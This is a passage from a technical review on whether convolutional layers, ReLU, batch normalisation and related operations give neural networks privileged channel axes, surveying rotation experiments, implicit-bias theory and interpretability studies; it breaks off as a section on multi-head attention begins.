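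y[p] = Σᵥ Wᵥ x[p + v].

Each offset has its own weight matrix, so a layer with 3×3 filters has nine. Suppose an earlier convolution with matrices Uᵥ produces x, with no activation function in between. The two layers absorb a rotation Q as follows.

1. Replace every Uᵥ with QUᵥ. The earlier layer then produces Qx[p] at every position, because Q can move outside the sum.
2. Replace every Wᵥ with WᵥQᵀ.
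3. The output is now Σᵥ WᵥQᵀQx[p + v]. As before, QᵀQ cancels, so the output is unchanged.

Biases rotate in the same way, and zeros added at the edges of an image stay zero. Average pooling, which replaces a block of positions with its mean, is also compatible with the rotation because it averages all channels in the same way. Max pooling is not compatible, since it picks the largest value in each channel separately.

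In a small example, one input channel has the values 1, 0, 1, 1. The first layer has two channels, A and B. A holds five times the current input value, and B holds five times the next one. The second layer combines both channels at the current and next positions. Q is a rotation by about 53 degrees, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Filter of channel A (current, next) | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
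| Filter of channel B (current, next) | (0, 5) | (4, 3) |
| Activation vectors (A, B) at positions 1 to 3 | (5, 0), (0, 5), (5, 5) | (3, 4), (−4, 3), (−1, 7) |
| Second-layer weights on (A, B), current position | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Second-layer weights on (A, B), next position | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Output at positions 1 and 2 | 10, 30 | 10, 30 |

The two networks give the same outputs, although each channel holds one input value in the original network and a mixture of two in the rotated one. A ReLU between the layers would leave the original output at 10 and 30, because no activation there is negative, but it would change the rotated output to 14 and 27. The ReLU therefore singles out the channel axes in an ordinary convolutional network, and convolution doesn't satisfy even the weak form of the claim for channels.

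### Positions and frequencies

Convolution does single out the axes that correspond to positions. With one channel and a row of 32 positions, a filter of width 3 corresponds to a 32×32 matrix with three non-zero entries in each row, and the same three values in every row. A random rotation of the positions would fill nearly all 1,024 entries, which no small filter can do.

It also singles out frequencies, because it applies the same filter everywhere. Moving the input one step along the row moves the output one step too, which makes the operation shift-equivariant. Let the row have D positions and join its ends, so that it forms a ring, and let e_k be the wave that completes k cycles around it: e_k[p] = exp(2πikp/D). Shifting this wave by v positions only multiplies it by exp(2πikv/D). A filter w therefore gives

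Σᵥ w[v] · e_k[p + v] = (Σᵥ w[v] · exp(2πikv/D)) · e_k[p].

The factor in brackets does not depend on p, so the output is the same wave multiplied by one number. The matrix of the convolution is therefore diagonal in the Fourier basis, whose axes are these waves. For example, a filter on four positions that replaces each value with the sum of itself and the next doubles the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) and removes the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1). It turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, −1, −1, 1), which has the same frequency but is stronger and slightly shifted.

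With several channels, the factor becomes a matrix that mixes the channels at frequency k. Convolution keeps the frequencies apart but can mix the channels within each one in any way, so it has preferred frequency axes and no preferred channel axes. (If the ends of the row do not join, as in most real networks, this holds only approximately near the edges.)

### Three linear networks that prefer different solutions

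An operation can treat frequencies separately without making a trained network favour any of them. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved that gradient descent does create such a preference in a simple case. They studied networks with D inputs, one output, L layers and no activation functions. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, β·x, however many layers it has. They compared three architectures:

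- a fully connected network;
- a convolutional network with one channel per layer, filters as wide as the input, and a fully connected last layer;
- a diagonal network, in which each unit connects only to the unit at the same position in the next layer.

All three can produce every possible β, so they differ only in which β training selects. A linear rule can separate the two classes in the data, and the loss is exponential, which behaves much like the usual classification loss. Under these conditions, the weights grow without limit during training, but the direction of β converges. Among the rules that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1, gradient descent favours those for which a particular norm is small.

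| Network | Norm | Basis in which it favours few non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ‖β‖₂, at any depth | none |
| Full-width convolutional | ‖β̂‖ with exponent 2/L | Fourier |
| Diagonal | ‖β‖ with exponent 2/L | standard |

Here β̂ is β written in the Fourier basis, and the norm with exponent q is (Σ|zᵢ|^q)^(1/q).

The norms differ because gradient descent in these networks tends towards weights with a small sum of squares, and the smallest sum that produces a given β depends on the architecture. In a two-layer diagonal network, βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ, and the smallest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² for a given product is 2|βᵢ|. The minimum for the whole network is therefore 2Σ|βᵢ|, which, for a given length of β, is lowest when only one entry is non-zero. A full-width convolutional network is a diagonal network in the Fourier basis, so the same calculation applies to β̂. For a two-layer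 fully connected network, the minimum is 2‖β‖₂, which depends only on the length of β.

For D = 4 and two layers, the costs of two rules of equal length are:

| β | Fully connected | Convolutional | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0), a single position | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½), a single frequency | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Depth strengthens the preference. With three layers, the costs of 2 and 4 in the last two columns become 3 and about 7.6.

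The theorem assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. With more than two layers, it guarantees only a stationary point of the norm, which need not be the minimum. Because β is a list of weights on input positions, the theorem explains why a convolutional network might rely on a few frequencies of its input. It cannot explain why a feature would occupy one hidden channel, since each hidden layer in the networks it covers has only one channel.

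*Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) extends the result to symmetries other than shifts, including those where the order of transformations matters, such as rotating and mirroring an image. Some Fourier coefficients are then matrices, and the penalty acts on their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space. Rotations do not change singular values, so the penalty favors no axis within such a matrix. The penalized axes therefore depend on the layer's symmetry.

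### Small filters and several channels

Filters in practice are much narrower than the image. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the minimum squared weight norm needed to represent β in two-layer linear networks with filters of any width K. At K = D they recover the preference for few frequencies. At K = 1 this minimum is proportional to ‖β‖₂, so the preference disappears.

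For widths in between, they prove that a β of length 1 has a cost between 2√(D/K) and 2√D. The costs of two rules of equal length can therefore differ by a factor of at most √K, which is about 1.7 for a filter of width 3, however long the row, and 5.7 for a full-width filter on 32 positions. They also found an exact formula for width 2, in which neighbouring frequencies receive similar weights. A small filter thus favours broad bands, if anything, and a strong preference for single frequencies requires wide filters.

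When the input had a single channel, the number of output channels did not affect the sum of squared weights required. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved this for linear networks and checked it on ReLU networks trained to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. With 1, 2, 4 or 8 output channels, the sum ended near 10.6 for 1×1 filters, 4.9 for 3×3 filters and 3.9 for 8×8 filters. A penalty on this sum therefore favors neither concentrating the computation in one channel nor spreading it across several.

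Inputs with several channels, such as colour images, give the clearest view of channel axes. With full-width filters and enough output channels, the cost is proportional to

Σ_k √(Σᵣ |β̂ᵣ[k]|²),

where β̂ᵣ[k] is the weight on frequency k in input channel r. The formula takes the length of the vector of channel weights at each frequency and adds up these lengths. Using fewer frequencies makes the sum smaller, but rotating the channels leaves every length as it was. So the preference that training adds has the same form as the symmetry of the operation, with special frequencies and interchangeable channel directions.

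Locality can matter without weight sharing. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) analyses a regularising effect that arises because gradient descent can settle only at solutions that are stable for its step size. The effect requires each neuron to be connected to a small patch of the input, and it persists even when every location has its own filter. Weight sharing only changes whether the penalty pools all locations or treats each one separately. But convolution's preferred frequencies depend on weight sharing, because without it the layer is not shift-equivariant.

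This is hard to check in the filters of a trained network. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that standard spectral methods fail for 3×3 filters, because nine weights sample the frequencies too coarsely.

### How many examples it takes to do without the axes

A fully connected network has no built-in notion of position, so it can need more training examples than a convolutional one. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, start from a symmetry of its training: rotating all the training and test inputs by the same matrix leaves the distribution of the network's predictions unchanged. This holds for gradient descent with or without momentum, and with or without a penalty on squared weights, provided that the first layer's initial weights are Gaussian. A first-layer neuron computes w·x, and the updates to w are combinations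 of the inputs, so they rotate with the inputs.

A network with this symmetry needs more data because it must learn every rotated version of a task as easily as the original. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that have d coordinates, only one of which is non-zero. That coordinate is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. After fewer than d/2 training examples, a new input has at least an even chance of being perpendicular to all of them. The symmetry then makes the prediction unrelated to the label, so the network is wrong on at least a quarter of all inputs.

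Their main theorem concerns inputs of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, labelled by whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. Any rotation-equivariant method needs on the order of d² examples, in line with the d(d − 1)/2 angles that specify a rotation in d dimensions. For a suitable two-layer convolutional network, the number of examples needed does not depend on d. That network pools over blocks of positions and has few weights, so much of the solution is already built into its architecture. The theorem proves a gap for a task that suits convolution, and the gap on ordinary images may be much smaller.

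A method that distinguishes the axes but ignores their order can also need far more examples than a convolutional network. The Adam optimiser breaks the rotation symmetry, but a fully connected network trained with it still treats all orderings of the pixels alike. Li and colleagues consider the task of telling whether the two white pixels in a row of d pixels are next to each other or have one pixel between them. A method that treats all orderings alike needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter, which is 100 examples for a row of 1,000 pixels. A small convolutional network needs about nine examples to get every case right with 99% probability, whatever the length of the row.

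They also trained networks on 32×32 colour images labelled by whether the first colour channel has a larger norm than the second. The convolutional networks did better on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs. This label depends on the stored channel axes, but the result isn't evidence that convolution favours them, because the symmetry argument applies to the convolutional network too. Rotating the three colours in the same way at every pixel would rotate its first-layer filters and leave its expected accuracy unchanged. Its advantage is that a rotation of three colours has only three angles, while a rotation of all 3,072 numbers in the image has about 4.7 million.

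### The same task at different frequencies

The Fourier results above concern linear networks, but full-size image classifiers also treat frequencies unequally. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built a family of tasks that differ only in one direction v. Each input is a greyscale image of 32×32 pixels,

x = y·v + noise,

where the label y is 1 or −1. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 in every direction perpendicular to v and none along v, so the sign of v·x always gives the right answer. In each task, v was a different wave from the Fourier basis, and the networks saw 10,000 training images.

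Logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, solved every version. The convolutional networks (apart from LeNet, a small early design) fitted nearly all of their training images, but their accuracy on new images depended on the frequency. Even DenseNet, a large modern network, generalised at only a few frequencies and memorised the training set at the rest. When the researchers removed most of the noise, the frequency still affected how long training took.

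Much of this preference comes from pooling. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, the differences between frequencies largely evened out and accuracy rose, although the networks now had more capacity to memorise. Pooling keeps fewer positions than it receives, so it combines several input frequencies into one output frequency, and a signal in one of them picks up noise from the others. Averaging before dropping positions also weakens some frequencies more than others. In the extreme case, averaging each pair in (1, −1, 1, −1) gives zero, which erases the signal. The small effect of the convolutions themselves fits the calculation by Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which narrow filters barely distinguish between frequencies.

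When v was a random direction instead of a wave, nearly all versions of the task gave the same accuracy. This is expected if frequency matters, because a random direction contains a little of every frequency. But the Fourier basis describes the preference only roughly. The researchers found each untrained network's preferred directions, which they call its neural anisotropy directions, by measuring how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input, averaged over random weights. In ResNet-18, these directions were combs of many frequencies, and in DenseNet-121 they were not ordered from low to high frequency.

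These directions also affected learning on CIFAR-10. The researchers added a faint pattern indicating the class to each training image. The network relied on this pattern and did badly on clean test images when the pattern lay along one of the most preferred directions. It did not use the pattern, and generalised almost perfectly, when the direction was one of the least preferred. The researchers also reversed the order of the images' coordinates in this basis, which moved content from preferred directions to the least preferred ones. The networks still fitted the rotated training set, but their test accuracy fell significantly.

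All of these directions lie in the space of input images, so they leave open how a network distributes a pattern over its channels.

### Depthwise convolution

Depthwise convolution, a common variant, does have preferred channel axes, even without an activation function. Each channel has its own filter, and its output depends only on that channel's input, so every matrix Wᵥ is diagonal. A 1×1 convolution usually follows to mix the channels. Depthwise layers need far fewer weights than standard convolutions, which made them popular in networks for mobile devices.

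Suppose channel A's filter copies the current value and channel B's filter copies the next one. The matrix for the current position then has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). After the 53-degree rotation from the earlier example, its rows are (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The 0.48 entries connect the two channels, so the rotated layer is no longer depthwise.

If the two filters had been identical, each Wᵥ would have been a multiple of the identity, and any rotation of the channels would have commuted with the layer. Filters that differ only in strength allow the same freedom, because the neighbouring layers can absorb the difference. If no filter is a multiple of another, the layer allows only reorderings and rescalings of the channels, as ReLU does, except that here a channel may also change sign. How strongly a depthwise layer singles out its channels therefore depends on how different its filters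 are.

In *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, Nazari and Rusch (2026) faced this constraint in language models that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size matrix. The models write to this matrix with vectors called keys and read from it with vectors called queries. Rotating keys and queries together leaves the result unchanged, so one could in principle rotate the most important directions onto a few coordinates and delete the others. But these models first pass keys and queries through depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and the rotation would turn these filters into full matrices that require more computation. Nazari and Rusch therefore kept the existing axes and deleted whole channels, often removing half of them with only a modest loss of quality.

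They also derived the depthwise filters that best approximate a rotated layer. Each is a weighted average of the original filters, with the squared entries of the rotation matrix as weights. In the two-channel example, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.36, 0.64) and (0.64, 0.36), which are more similar to each other.

However, the filters in trained models may not differ much. Nazari and Rusch found that the filters within an attention head of a standard model were highly similar. They then trained models of 370 million parameters in which all channels of a head share one filter, which makes the convolution compatible with every rotation. Average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 43.8%, against 44.2% with separate filters. These models still apply an elementwise function called SiLU after the convolution, so the complete layer still singles out the channel axes.

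Depthwise filters in image classifiers are also repetitive. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) builds on earlier work that sorted millions of trained filters into a few classes, which resemble Gaussian blurs and their derivatives (a first derivative responds to edges). ConvNeXt, a recent image classifier, performed almost as well with idealised versions of these shapes in place of its learned filters. If a layer of 384 channels used only eight shapes, an average of 48 channels would share each one, and rotating the channels within a group would have the same effect before or after the convolution. In practice, depthwise convolution may therefore separate only a handful of channel groups and hardly favour any axes within each group. Neither study measured whether features align with single channels.

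### Grouped convolution and branches

Grouped convolution makes such groups explicit by dividing the channels so that each output channel depends only on the input channels in its own group. Every Wᵥ is then block-diagonal, and a rotation passes through if it mixes channels only within groups. The operation therefore singles out whole groups of channels. In depthwise convolution, each group is a single channel.

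AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning for images, used two groups because its designers had to spread it over two graphics processors. They noticed that one half of the first layer held black-and-white filters for oriented edges, while the other held detectors for smooth areas of colour. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, report that the same division appears after retraining AlexNet, giving other architectures two branches in their first layers, or training on photographs of places instead of objects. In a layer without branches, by contrast, a feature is equally likely to appear in any neuron.

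They found clearer cases in InceptionV1, an image classifier whose layers have four parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In one layer, all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white were in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 features related to curves were in a branch with 96 of the 480. If features fell into branches at random, the probabilities of these groupings would be below one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰. Both branches had larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit some features better. But because the two layers contain similar features, filter size alone would not explain why the large filters specialise in colour in one layer and curves in the other. In the later layers of AlexNet, they saw only small clusters that they could not confidently distinguish from noise.

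Voss and colleagues suggest that specialisation reinforces itself. Once the first layer of a branch holds a few colour features, the second layer can build colour features most easily, which makes further colour features in the first layer more useful. The branches may also follow a division that would exist without them. When they analysed the connection strengths between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, the main pattern separated colour from black-and-white neurons, and the second seemed to separate them by frequency. They then built a network with four branches in its first layer, one for fine black-and-white patterns, one for medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one for medium colour patterns, and one for coarse colour patterns.

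## What trained convolutional networks show

Branches can gather related features into one group of channels, but each feature may still be spread over many channels within that group. Two early studies reached opposite conclusions about whether features in trained convolutional networks occupy single channels.

### Random directions that look meaningful

Researchers often interpret a unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for something they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions, which are weighted sums of all the units in a layer. They tested a convolutional network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, and judged the results by eye. The top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme, just as those for a single unit did. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that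 the meaning lies in the space of activation vectors as a whole and that single units have no special role in it.

Four years later, Bau and colleagues took this conclusion as their default hypothesis. If recognisable concepts lie in most directions, rotating a layer should change which concepts its channels detect but leave the number about the same. The number should fall if training instead aligns concepts with the channel axes. They scored each layer by counting how many of 1,197 labelled concepts at least one channel detected with the top 0.5% of its activations.

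The 80% fall mentioned earlier came from a random rotation of the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise types of scene. Partial rotations removed fewer detectors, and the loss grew with the size of the rotation. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of scene types and the other on objects. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

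Zhou and colleagues also checked that the rotated features were still useful. They froze a scene-trained AlexNet up to the pooling layer after conv5, then reset the fully connected layers above it to random weights and retrained them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining. The next weight matrix could compensate for the rotation because no elementwise function stood between them, and the experiment shows that ordinary training finds weights that do so. The experiment did not test a rotation before conv5's own ReLU.

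### Why the two studies could disagree

The top images for a direction show only its strongest activations, whereas the overlap score covers every position above the threshold in the whole dataset. For some rotated directions, such as one that responded to heads, Zhou and colleagues found that the top images looked highly consistent but the overlap with the labelled regions was lower than for the best single channel.

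An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that dog heads fill 0.5% of all positions, and that one channel has an activation of 100 on the clearest fiftieth of them, 10 on the rest and 0 everywhere else. Its top 0.5% of positions are exactly the dog heads, so its overlap is perfect. In a random direction, each of 256 channels has a weight of about 0.06, positive or negative, though a few weights are larger. Suppose the dog channel's weight is 0.15 and the other channels together add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. The clearest dog heads now score about 15, which noise alone almost never reaches, so a person looking at the top images would see only dogs. The other dog heads score about 1.5 and are mostly indistinguishable from the noise. The top 0.5% of positions therefore contains few dog heads, and the overlap is about 0.02, half the threshold for a detector.

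A random direction's highest activations can come mainly from whichever channel dominates it, so Szegedy and colleagues may have described the top images correctly but drawn too strong a conclusion from them. Human raters judged 194 of the 256 channels in conv5 to be interpretable, but they also relied on top image patches. Without ratings of rotated channels, it is hard to know how many of the 194 reflect alignment.

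On balance, the evidence favours partial alignment with channels. Part of the 80% fall could still come from the shape that ReLU gives the activations, which a rotation destroys. But the fall was large and recurred in three networks, and activation shape alone inflates a count of labelled concepts less easily than it inflates kurtosis.

### Batch normalisation

One of the variants that Zhou and colleagues trained had far fewer detectors than the standard AlexNet, although it was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). It used batch normalisation, a technique that standardises each channel over a batch of training images:

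x̂_c = γ_c · (x_c − μ_c)/σ_c + β_c,

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of channel c, and γ_c and β_c are a learned scale and shift. Three repeats of the standard network from different random weights gave similar numbers of detectors, so luck in the starting weights is an unlikely cause.

Their explanation is that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations and so makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. Whitening in the strict sense makes all channels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and every rotation preserves that state. Batch normalisation, however, only equalises the variances. Take two uncorrelated channels with variances of 9 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviations, 3 and 1, does whiten them. If one first rotates them by 45 degrees, both have a variance of 5 and their correlation is −0.8. Dividing both by √5 leaves that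 correlation unchanged, so the result is not a rotated version of the first one. During training, then, batch normalisation treats the channel axes as special. (After training, the means and standard deviations are fixed numbers, and the neighbouring weights could absorb them along with any rotation.)

ReLU would also stop batch normalisation from letting the axes drift, because ReLU still acts in every layer. If batch normalisation did let them drift, rotating a network that uses it should remove few detectors. But ResNet-50 uses it throughout, and Godfrey and colleagues found that rotation reduced the share of its units that match a concept.

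So the loss of detectors still has no good explanation. It is not an artefact of scale, because the score uses the top 0.5% of each channel's own activations and doesn't change if a channel is shifted or stretched. Centring each channel near zero may make it active on about half of all inputs, and therefore less selective, unless the network learns a strongly negative shift, but none of these studies tested this. The effect also doesn't seem to carry over simply to other architectures. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which both use batch normalisation, had more distinct detectors than VGG, GoogLeNet or AlexNet, but they also have more channels, and VGG had the most detectors per channel.

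### Channels that recur across networks

Matching channels between separately trained networks can show, without labels, whether the axes are special. In the first layer, one can also check by looking at the filters. Many of AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters are recognisable edge detectors, and when Khosla and Williams rotated them at random, the resulting mixtures barely resembled edges.

In the gradual rotation test described earlier, the average correlation between matched channels fell steadily in both early and late layers. This held for pairs of ResNet-20 networks that differed only in their starting weights, for a ResNet-20 paired with a VGG16, and for networks trained on different image sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

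*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) extended the test to every convolutional layer of four larger networks, using one value per channel from the centre of the image. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across layers for pairs of networks trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs.

| Network | Stored axes | One network rotated |
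|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation lowered the score in every layer of these networks. In one layer of ResNet-18 the stored axes scored about three times as high as the rotated ones, but in some layers of ResNet-50 the difference was under 3%. When the same architectures were trained on CIFAR-100, the differences were mostly smaller, and rotation slightly raised the score in one layer of ResNet-50. Rotation also lowered the score by about 15% on average in a ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a method that learns to recognise altered copies of the same image, so shared axes do not depend on class labels.

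The third column shows a matched correlation of 0.74 even between a network and a randomly rotated partner, presumably because a few strong patterns run through many channels. A high score alone is therefore not evidence of shared axes. Allowing any rotation in the match (the Procrustes measure) raised the scores well above those for one-to-one matching, while allowing arbitrary linear maps raised them only a little further. Independently trained networks therefore share most of their geometry but only some of their axes.

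It is unclear when in training the axes become shared. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost all of the similarity between networks arises in the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy stops improving. They take this as evidence that shared image statistics and architecture cause the similarity, and against Yamins and Nayebi's view that hard tasks force networks towards the same solution. But they tracked similarity with the Procrustes measure, which ignores rotations, so the shared geometry could appear in the first pass and the shared axes much later.

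### Axes shared with brains

Neuroscientists similarly dispute whether the tuning of single neurons matters or only the geometry of the whole population. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and artificial networks trained on the same sense. It also reports that these axes allow fewer active neurons, less wiring to later stages, and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

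Kapoor and colleagues found an even closer match between people than between artificial networks. In brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs, matching voxels one-to-one did almost as well as matching with free rotations in five visual regions. However, each voxel is a small block of tissue that pools the activity of a great many neurons. Neurons with similar tuning often lie close together, so voxels could correspond between people even if single neurons don't.

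Brains do not copy one filter to every position, as a convolutional layer does, so if brains have privileged axes, weight sharing cannot be necessary for such axes. Khosla and Williams did find that convolutional networks matched the brain's object-recognition pathway better than vision transformers did when they compared unit by unit, although a measure based on linear prediction showed hardly any difference. But they compared each network's second-to-last representation. In the convolutional networks, ReLU directly shapes this representation, and in AlexNet the representation comes from a fully connected layer. Because the networks differ in several ways at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of convolution.

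### Training networks to match or avoid given axes

All of this evidence is correlational. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) instead manipulated the alignment in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 MyrtleCNNs, a smaller convolutional design, to classify CIFAR-10 images, each for 20 passes through the data. They added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalised similarity to a reference network at one chosen layer, measured by soft matching. The reported statistics imply ten networks for each combination of layer and reward or penalty, and therefore five layers for AlexNet and four for MyrtleCNN.

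At every layer, the networks that had to match the reference were more accurate than those that had to avoid it (p < 0.0001 for each layer), and the gap grew with depth. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that privileged axes improve performance when a nonlinear activation function has broken the symmetry between directions.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of axis alignment, because a network penalized for matching a reference network can lower its soft matching score either by rotating the reference's features or by replacing them with less useful ones. The second would reduce accuracy even if axes were irrelevant. Conversely, rewarding a match to a trained network passes on some of what that network has learned. A cleaner experiment would hold the Procrustes similarity fixed and vary only the match between axes. A third group, trained with neither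 the penalty nor the reward, would also help show whether matching improves accuracy or avoiding a match reduces it. The abstract gives no accuracies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The experiment also cannot isolate which component makes the axes matter, because both designs are convolutional and all 180 networks had an activation function.

### Polysemantic channels

Many channels in a network can respond to several things, even if the network shares channels with other networks and loses most of its detectors when its representation is rotated. *Network Dissection* labels each channel with its best-matching concept, which hides such mixtures. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet channel that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalisations of a concept. That is plausible for horses and dogs, which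 are both four-legged animals, but less so for the second channel, unless it is seen as a detector of smooth pale shapes.

A channel's label also depends on the activation threshold used to assign it. At the strict threshold of 0.5%, one channel matched paintings and another matched horses. At looser thresholds, which include lower activations, the best match for both was the colour brown. Neither label is wrong, but a later layer receives the channel's whole range of values, and most of that range may carry information about brown things in general.

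Early work found clearer mixtures in fully connected layers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated images that strongly activate a given unit, starting from different kinds of picture. Hidden units in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 tended to respond to a variety of concepts, and for one fc6 unit the procedure kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Fully connected layers have single-unit axes for the same reason that convolutional layers do, but these examples don't show how common mixtures are among convolutional channels.

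One response is to look for better directions than the channels. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports that dimensionality reduction can often find combinations of neurons that encode a single feature, which suggests that some networks spread features over several neurons. This is consistent with the rotation results, since channels can do better than random directions but worse than directions found by a search, as the stored axes did in the language models that de Varda and colleagues tested.

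If channels are polysemantic because a layer has too few of them, wider layers should contain more single-concept channels. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened conv5 from 256 to 768 channels. The number of distinct concepts with a detector rose considerably, while accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more concepts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either the network had reached its capacity to separate concepts or the task needed no others. The fixed list of concept labels may also have limited the count.

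### Whether larger and newer models have clearer units

The same reasoning suggests that much larger networks should have more interpretable units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 people and nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. For each of 767 randomly chosen units, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time.

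When the examples were natural photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better with any of the newer models than with GoogLeNet, and slightly worse with the most recent ones, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made practically no difference to the average. When the examples were synthetic images optimised to activate a unit, people did worse for every model.

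The new images came from the extremes of each unit's activations, so this test has a similar weakness to the 2013 study. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew them from slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile, performance fell sharply for both of the networks they retested. With synthetic examples, it was close to chance. People had learned what images that produce the strongest activations have in common, but could not predict responses to other images. Zimmermann and colleagues checked that activations taper off smoothly, without a separate cluster of extreme values, which makes it less likely that the harder questions tested a second, distinct behaviour.

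The study explicitly assumes that features are axis-aligned, with the better-than-chance scores as partial justification. That justification is weak without a rotated control, because random directions might also let people tell the top images from the bottom ones, as the findings of Szegedy and colleagues suggest. The study does establish that scale has not made single units easier to understand, so if larger networks have less superposition, this test does not detect it.

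### How much of this is due to convolution

Kapoor and colleagues provide the clearest contrast between architectures. They trained several copies of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Rotating one copy left the one-to-one matching score about the same in every layer, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They describe a fundamental split in which convolutional networks converge on shared neuron axes but vision transformers do not.

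The comparison between transformers and convolutional networks does not hold the nonlinearity fixed. ReLU acts directly on the channels of the convolutional networks. The transformer measurements were taken at the class token, a special position that gathers information for the final classification. A layer's output at that position normally belongs to the residual stream, where no elementwise function acts directly, so an explanation based on the activation function predicts the observed lack of shared axes in the transformers' vectors. The transformers were also trained for only 25 passes through the data, compared with 80 or 100 for the other networks.

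Zimmermann and colleagues tested units in the transformer's feedforward layers, which are fairer to compare with convolutional channels, and people understood them nearly as well as the channels. However, the test did not include rotations, so it measured how clear the units were and not whether they aligned with the coordinate axes. The models also differ in much besides convolution. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that matching between two families of vision transformers improves when the procedure may rotate one of them. This adds little, because allowing rotations also improves the match between convolutional networks, and the study did not run the same comparison on them.

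*ReLU, Sparseness, and the Encoding of Optic Flow in Neural Networks* comes closest to comparing architectures with the activation function held fixed. It examines how convolutional and fully connected networks with the same activation functions encode optic flow, the patterns of motion that an observer sees while moving. The convolutional networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU developed very similar distributions of preferred directions across units. The distributions in the fully connected networks with the same two functions resembled neither those in the convolutional networks nor each other. Architecture thus affects what single units respond to. But the distribution of preferences does not measure alignment, because it does not show whether a rotated set of units would do worse.

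The optimiser is less of a concern for the older results than for recent ones. AlexNet was trained in 2012 by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, two years before Adam appeared. Zhou and colleagues do not name the optimiser for their scene-recognition versions of it, but if they kept the original recipe, Adam's separate treatment of each stored coordinate did not contribute to the 80% fall.

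Two results from earlier sections come closer to separating the effect of convolution from that of the activation function. Rotation did not reduce the number of concept detectors in the two convolutional networks of Godfrey and colleagues that lacked an activation function at the measured point, so convolution can occur without measurable alignment. Bird's clusters formed in fully connected networks, so a preference for axes can arise without convolution.

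Convolution might still strengthen an alignment that ReLU makes possible, for example because a channel has to be useful at every position of the image. None of the studies discussed here tested this, which would require comparing convolutional and fully connected networks with the same activation function, optimiser and data, and rotating the values just before the activation function.

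## Multi-head attention: which axes the operation itself singles out

The nonlinear step in an attention layer acts on scores, one for each pair of positions, and not on individual coordinates of an activation vector. We can therefore examine attention the same way as convolution, by changing the basis inside the layer and checking whether the neighbouring weights can compensate.

### One head

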